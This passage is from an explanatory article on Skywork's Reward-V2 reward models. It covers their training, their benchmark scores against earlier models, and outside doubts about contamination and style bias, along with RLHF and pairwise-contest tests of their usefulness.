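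The team also reports that a preliminary 8B model outperformed the previous best open model, the 70B INF-ORM, after training on just 1.8% of the 16 million pairs, or about 290,000. This comparison uses six benchmarks and excludes RewardBench 2, which did not exist yet. The result suggests that the data is high quality, but a developer could not get the same 290,000 pairs by paying for only 290,000 labels, because they came from a pool that had already gone through the pipeline.

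### Eight models and seven benchmarks

The series has eight reward models. Four are built on Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The other four are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 or 3.2, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the 8B size comes in a standard and a 40M version. The team left out larger backbones because they would cost more to train and run.

As in 2024, the team trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, this time making a single pass through the data in batches of 10,240 pairs. The 26 million pairs therefore took only about 2,500 updates, roughly twice as many as the 2024 models needed for a dataset some 300 times smaller. Training with these large batches took about 35% less compute than with batches of 256 and did not change the final scores.

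Besides the original RewardBench, the team tested the models on six newer benchmarks:

- RewardBench 2 requires the right answer to outscore several wrong ones, and typical scores are about 20 points lower than on the original.
- PPE Preference has 16,000 pairs with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers.
- PPE Correctness takes prompts from mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following tests, with 32 answers to each prompt and a known way to check them.
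- RMB covers 49 kinds of realistic task, split between helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels from GPT-4 that people verified.
- RM-Bench pairs answers that differ in a small but important detail, and varies their style to see whether polish misleads the reward model.
- JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is objectively correct.

The scores below are the team's own, with the best 2024 Skywork model and INF-ORM for comparison:

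| Model | Reward­Bench | Reward­Bench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Pref. | PPE Corr. | Judge­Bench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
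| V2 Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| V2 Llama 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| V2 Llama 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| V2 Llama 8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

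The smallest model almost matches the 27B model from the year before, with about one forty-fifth of the parameters. The 1.7B model has a higher average than INF-ORM, although it is behind on both versions of RewardBench. The 40M model leads the 2024 model by 17.4 points on average but by only 3.5 on RewardBench, so an evaluation on RewardBench alone would not have shown most of this progress.

The difference between the 2024 and 2025 models is clearest on RM-Bench. In its hardest setting, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The 2024 27B model chose correctly only 42.1% of the time, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often rewarded style over content. The standard 8B model from 2025 scored 86.5%, and the 40M version scored 93.5%.

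The reward models also score about as well as the language models that labeled their data. As a group, those judges averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the standard 8B model and below the 40M version. The judges did better on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where the task is to find the right answer, and the 40M model did better on the other five. A developer who needs millions of scores would save considerable compute by using an 8B model instead of a panel of much larger ones.

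### The unreleased data, and the leaders in 2026

Anyone can download the eight models. The Qwen3 versions use the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and the others use Meta's Llama license terms. The SynPref-40M dataset does not appear to be public. The download links in Skywork's July 2025 announcement lead to the models, the code page and the paper, and the code page links to no dataset. On the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one reader asked whether the team would release the data, and another asked for the data or the pipeline code. Neither request has a visible reply.

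Skywork was more open in 2024, when it published all its training data. Other researchers can use the new models but can't inspect the labels or repeat the filtering. They still use the 2024 dataset of 80,000 pairs, and two papers from November 2026, *RightDiff* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, train new reward models partly on it.

The 40M model still ranks first on RewardBench, RMB, RM-Bench and PPE Preference in 2026, according to Wizwand, a website that collects published benchmark results. It no longer leads on JudgeBench, where a system called OpenRS has 93.3, or on RewardBench 2, where the top score is 92.1. Wizwand's list may lack the strongest models from late 2026 because it depends on which papers the site has collected.

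Most newer competitors use a general language model that reasons about the answers before it decides, often with written criteria or tools. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a 27B language model a set procedure for judging answers, along with checklists and code tools to consult when needed. It averaged 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 85.6 for Skywork's standard 8B model, which still did better on RM-Bench. Their table omits the 40M model, whose reported scores on the same three tests average 88.6. Skill-RM reached 89.1 when Chen and colleagues also supplied evaluation materials specific to each question, which the Skywork models did not have. Skill-RM takes several steps to reach a judgement, while a Skywork model needs a single pass, and the extra steps add up quickly because RLHF requires a score for every answer.

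## What outside tests say about the scores

The 2024 27B model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but it often preferred the better-styled answer even when that answer was wrong, a weakness that RewardBench largely missed. RM-Bench exposes this weakness by varying the style of paired correct and faulty answers. The original answers were all detailed and formatted in Markdown (with headings, lists and bold text), and a language model rewrote each one in two plainer styles, detailed plain text and a short version. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the faulty one gives nine combinations. In the three "easy" ones the correct answer has the richer style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the faulty answer has the richer style. A model that judged only content would do equally well on all three groups.

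| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| 2024 Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| ArmoRM | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The 27B model's below-chance score on the hard pairs was probably not bad luck in one training run. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the v0.2 data with five random seeds, and the average score was 42.4 on the hard pairs and 87.6 on the easy ones. They also cite earlier work showing that the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models learn a strong preference for longer answers from this mild imbalance.

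ArmoRM, which supplied most of the labels for Skywork's 2024 data, scored better on the hard pairs than either Skywork model. The Magpie datasets pair the answers ArmoRM scored highest and lowest for each prompt, which may have amplified its bias. If ArmoRM favored rich style even slightly, this pairing would tend to select the largest differences in style.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training pairs without changing them. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench, then retrained with weights chosen to raise the hard score while letting the easy one fall. The hard score rose by 14.2 points, the easy score fell by 14.0, and the overall score barely changed. A finer version of the method raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score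 by 4.3. Style bias therefore depends heavily on how the data is weighted. The experiment also shows that a developer can raise a benchmark score by using the benchmark to guide training, without training on any test pairs and without improving the model elsewhere.

### The reissued 2024 models on newer tests

Retraining on v0.2, after Skywork removed most of the flagged overlap, raised both models' RewardBench scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives results for both versions on six newer tests, where the picture is mixed:

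| Benchmark | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| PPE Preference | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

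The 27B model's average rose by 0.7 points and the 8B model's fell by 1.0. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the five runs by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.7 points on RM-Bench and 0.8 on RewardBench 2, so two runs that differ only in their seed would often score a point apart.

The 8B model's 7.1-point drop on RM-Bench is far too large for that, but the figure is in some doubt. Another table by the Skywork team gives the retrained model a score of 72.1, which would mean there was no drop. The lower score matches the breakdown by difficulty, so it is more likely to be correct. The breakdown is odd, though, because the model does worse on both easy and hard pairs than on normal ones, while a simple preference for rich style would raise the easy score and lower the hard one.

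Liu and colleagues suggested that the preferences in the deleted pairs conflicted with those in RewardBench. If the deleted preferences had been bad in general, removing them should have helped on most tests. It did not, so the improvement looks fairly specific to RewardBench.

### Doubts about the V2 scores

Within days of the V2 models' release in July 2025, Zhilin Wang published *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, which argues that their results looked too good to accept at face value. The models seemed to have solved the style problem and most others. Wang builds competing reward models at NVIDIA, but the V2 models are public, so anyone can check the argument.

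Wang bases the case partly on Skywork having released the data for its 2024 models but not for V2. Wang also points out that the 40M model improved on every benchmark at once, although the benchmarks have little in common. Across existing reward models, for example, the correlation between PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 was only 0.03. The JudgeBench result surprised Wang most. Wang measured the 40M model's score at 82%, against 80.9% on the official leaderboard for the previous leader, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. JudgeBench questions need careful reasoning, and o3-mini generates thousands of tokens before it answers, while the 40M model does about as much computation as it takes to generate one token.

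The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from models that mostly had similar training data and doesn't rule out that much better data would help on both tests. The JudgeBench result is harder to explain, although recognising a correct solution can be easier than producing one.

Wang also pointed to the gap between the Llama and Qwen3 backbones. The standard Llama 8B model averages 85.8 and the Qwen3 8B model 79.3, although both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Wang suspected that the older Llama model had somehow combined with the preference data to produce contamination. The post gives larger gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those match the scores of the 40M Llama model, which was trained on 14 million more pairs. With the standard Llama model, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

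The gap between the Llama and Qwen3 models is still large, but only at the 8B size. The 3B Llama model averages 77.1 and the 4B Qwen3 model 77.8. Moving up to 8B adds 8.7 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen3. One innocent explanation is that the team used Llama 3.1 8B for at least one preliminary model and may have made choices that best suited that backbone.

### Deleting an instruction that should not matter

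Wang did not have the training data, so Wang tested for overfitting indirectly, using JudgeBench's knowledge questions. These are multiple-choice questions whose prompts end by asking the model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The repetition makes answers easier to extract automatically and has nothing to do with which answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which still stated the chosen letter once. A reward model that judges the content should score about the same before and after these deletions.

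There are 154 questions, so each is worth 0.65 points:

| Model | Original | After deletion | Drop | Questions lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V2 Llama 8B-40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 2024 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | about 8 |
| 2024 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

Every model's score fell, including those of the 2024 models, so a drop of about 5 points seems to be a normal effect of the change. A plausible explanation is that a reward model computes its score from its internal state at the end of the answer, where the original format repeats the chosen letter five times.

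The 40M model lost 14 more questions than the standard Llama model. If the two models' changes are independent, that difference is roughly two to three standard errors, so it is probably real, but it comes from one small test. Wang calls the design imperfect and says only that the 40M model may have gamed the benchmarks.

The result is consistent with overfitting to JudgeBench's format, and it eliminates the 40M model's lead over the standard version on these questions. It doesn't show that JudgeBench questions were in the training data, because the extra 14 million pairs could have contained many multiple-choice answers in a similar format, and the model could have learned to rely on the format from those.

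The standard V2 model led the 2024 v0.2 model by 15.0 points before the deletion and by 16.2 after it, so none of its advantage depended on the repeated letters. Wang's scores without the deletion are within three questions of the Skywork team's figures for the three V2 models, so the reported scores are reproducible, though this doesn't explain what caused them.

### The team's own evidence

The 2026 version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* addresses several of these doubts, though not always conclusively. To guard against contamination, the team filtered the data for 13-word runs shared with the benchmarks and checked more widely for shared runs of 5 to 13 words. The main sentence of JudgeBench's repeat-the-letter instruction has 15 words, so if the filter covered JudgeBench's prompts, it should have caught any training prompt containing that sentence verbatim. It would still miss reworded prompts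 and multiple-choice questions with reordered options, which Wang gives as another example.

The team also trained reward models on other backbones. The Gemma 2 9B version averaged 82.8, about halfway between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored 86.1 on RM-Bench and 77.9 on JudgeBench. So high scores are not limited to Llama, and part of the gap may come from Qwen3 being a less suitable backbone. But the team trained all these models on the same preference data, so the comparison cannot rule out contamination in that data.

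The team's internal set of held-out pairs avoids the problem of public benchmarks. On this set, the standard Llama 8B model matched human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the 4B Qwen3 model, 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures suggest that the model learned more than how to score well on public tests. However, because the same team made the set, it may reflect the same guidelines as the training labels, which would favor the team's own models. The comparison also leaves out the 2024 models and the 40M version.

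The most useful addition is an RLHF experiment, which Wang had found missing from the 2025 version. The team used four of its reward models to train two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the results on ArenaHard (two versions), MT-Bench and WildBench. These are chat tests in which a language model grades the answers. The last two columns give the average score of each trained language model:

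| Reward model used | Reward­Bench | Average of seven tests | Trained Llama | Trained Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both language models, ranking the reward models by their average over seven benchmarks gives the same order as ranking them by RLHF results. Ranking by RewardBench alone puts one pair in the wrong order, with the 2024 27B model above the 4B V2 model. A high RewardBench score also did not guarantee that RLHF would improve a model. The 2024 8B reward model scored 93.1, but the Llama model trained with it did worse than one with supervised fine-tuning alone.

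Four reward models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the team reports no repeated runs. It took the RLHF prompts from its own pool of preference data, which may have favored the V2 models. The improvements in the trained language models are also much smaller than the benchmark scores might suggest. Replacing the 2024 27B reward model with the V2 Llama 8B model raises the benchmark average by 14.6 points, but raises the trained Llama's average by only 6.5 and the trained Qwen's by 3.3. The best of these language models only narrowly beat the official chat versions from Meta and Alibaba, which averaged 40.2 and 51.2. Still, this is the best available evidence that the V2 models are more useful than their predecessors, and contamination of the reward model benchmarks cannot easily explain the improvements.

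### A contest that reverses the ranking

An outside test from January 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models on the answers the models disagreed about most. They took 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, rewrote them to reduce the risk of contamination, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.

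Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues first converted each model's scores to a range from 0 to 1:

s′ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

For two reward models A and B, and two answers to the same prompt, the disagreement is

D = |[s′A(answer 1) − s′A(answer 2)] − [s′B(answer 1) − s′B(answer 2)]|.

They selected the 10 answer pairs with the largest D for each of the 45 possible match-ups. That makes 450 cases, with 90 for each reward model. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better, and a reward model won a case if it agreed with Claude and its opponent did not. The table adds the seven-benchmark averages from *Skywork-Reward-V2* where they exist:

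| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with judge | Average of seven tests |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2024 Skywork 27B | 91.6% | 70.5 |
| 2 | QRM 27B | 74.8% | 65.0 |
| 3 | Mistral 7B reward model | 65.3% | – |
| 4 | URM 8B | 49.9% | 69.9 |
| 5 | ArmoRM 8B | 48.3% | 67.4 |
| 6 | 2024 Skywork 8B | 44.1% | 70.1 |
| 7 | V2 Qwen3 8B | 37.6% | 79.3 |
| 8 | OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 36.7% | – |
| 9 | V2 Llama 3B | 26.0% | 77.1 |
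| 10 | V2 Llama 8B | 24.9% | 85.8 |

The agreement rates don't measure ordinary accuracy. They average almost exactly 50%, as expected when one model is right and the other wrong in nearly every case. A model could agree with Claude on most ordinary pairs and still disagree with it on three quarters of these. Extreme disagreements still matter for RLHF, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

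The judge, Claude, does not seem to be the main problem. On 200 of the selected pairs, Claude's verdicts matched the majority vote of three language-processing researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other language models gave nearly the same verdicts. The ranking was also stable over five runs with different prompts and answers.

The conversion of scores is more worrying, because a few extreme scores can set the scale. Suppose model A's scores run from −30 to 30 and model B's from −5 to 5. A gap of 3 points between two answers becomes 0.05 for A and 0.3 for B. The largest disagreements will then mostly be pairs with a large gap in B's scores and a small one in A's. If B usually picks the better answer when its gap is large, it will win many cases partly because of how its scores are spread out. Repeating the contest with new prompts wouldn't reveal this, since every run uses the same conversion.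 A simple check would be to rank each model's scores and compare the ranks.

Other results make it hard to treat the ranking as a measure of overall quality. An old OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a much smaller kind of language model, ranked above two V2 models. QRM came second, although it scored only 52.3% on PPE Preference, where random guessing would match 50% of the human votes.

Style may explain part of the reversal. On RM-Bench, the contest's top model often chose a wrong answer written in a richer style, while the last-place model made this mistake least often of the ten. Luo and colleagues report cases where reward models chose a short answer although the question called for a fuller one. In one case, about a lemming jumping off a cliff, a Skywork model chose the shorter answer and Claude chose the more comprehensive one. On RM-Bench, the short answer is the right choice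 when the long one contains an error, but when both answers are correct, extra detail may be an advantage. The V2 models may have overcorrected for a bias toward rich style and acquired a bias toward short answers, but a few examples cannot establish that. Comparing the lengths of the preferred answers across all 450 cases would provide better evidence.

### From accuracy to usefulness

Best-of-N sampling is a middle ground between measuring benchmark accuracy and running full RLHF. The reward model has to pick the best of many answers, so one badly overrated answer is enough to spoil the result. On RMB's version of this test, the Skywork team reports 61.5 for the 2024 27B model, 82.6 for the standard V2 Llama 8B and 86.4 for the 40M version. A larger N would give a seriously flawed reward model more chances to pick a bad answer, but on PPE Correctness it improved the results for every V2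 model on every task, except the 1.7B model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Some benchmarks predict such results better than others. The studies that *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites found weak or even inverse relationships between RewardBench scores and performance in use. RewardBench 2 scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and RLHF results than scores on earlier tests do. The standard V2 Llama 8B model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and the 2024 27B model scored 75.3, the same order as in the RLHF experiment. Wang notes that RewardBench 2 came out only in June 2025, while nearly all the other tests had been public since October 2024. That left less time for its material to get into V2's training data.

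Zhilin Wang's proposals for openness labels and private test data draw on an argument by the economist George Akerlof, who described how a market fails when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. If a leaderboard treats open and secret data alike, developers who publish everything are at a disadvantage, because others can inspect their work while rivals can tune to the tests without being seen. Careful developers may eventually stop taking part as a result.

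Wang's third proposal is to train the same language model with each reward model and compare the results, though Wang worries about the cost. The Skywork team has already done a small version of this in its RLHF experiment, with two language models and four reward models. Skywork's reward models are free to download, so an outside group could repeat the experiment with new prompts and several random seeds, and add the 40M model and a few competitors.
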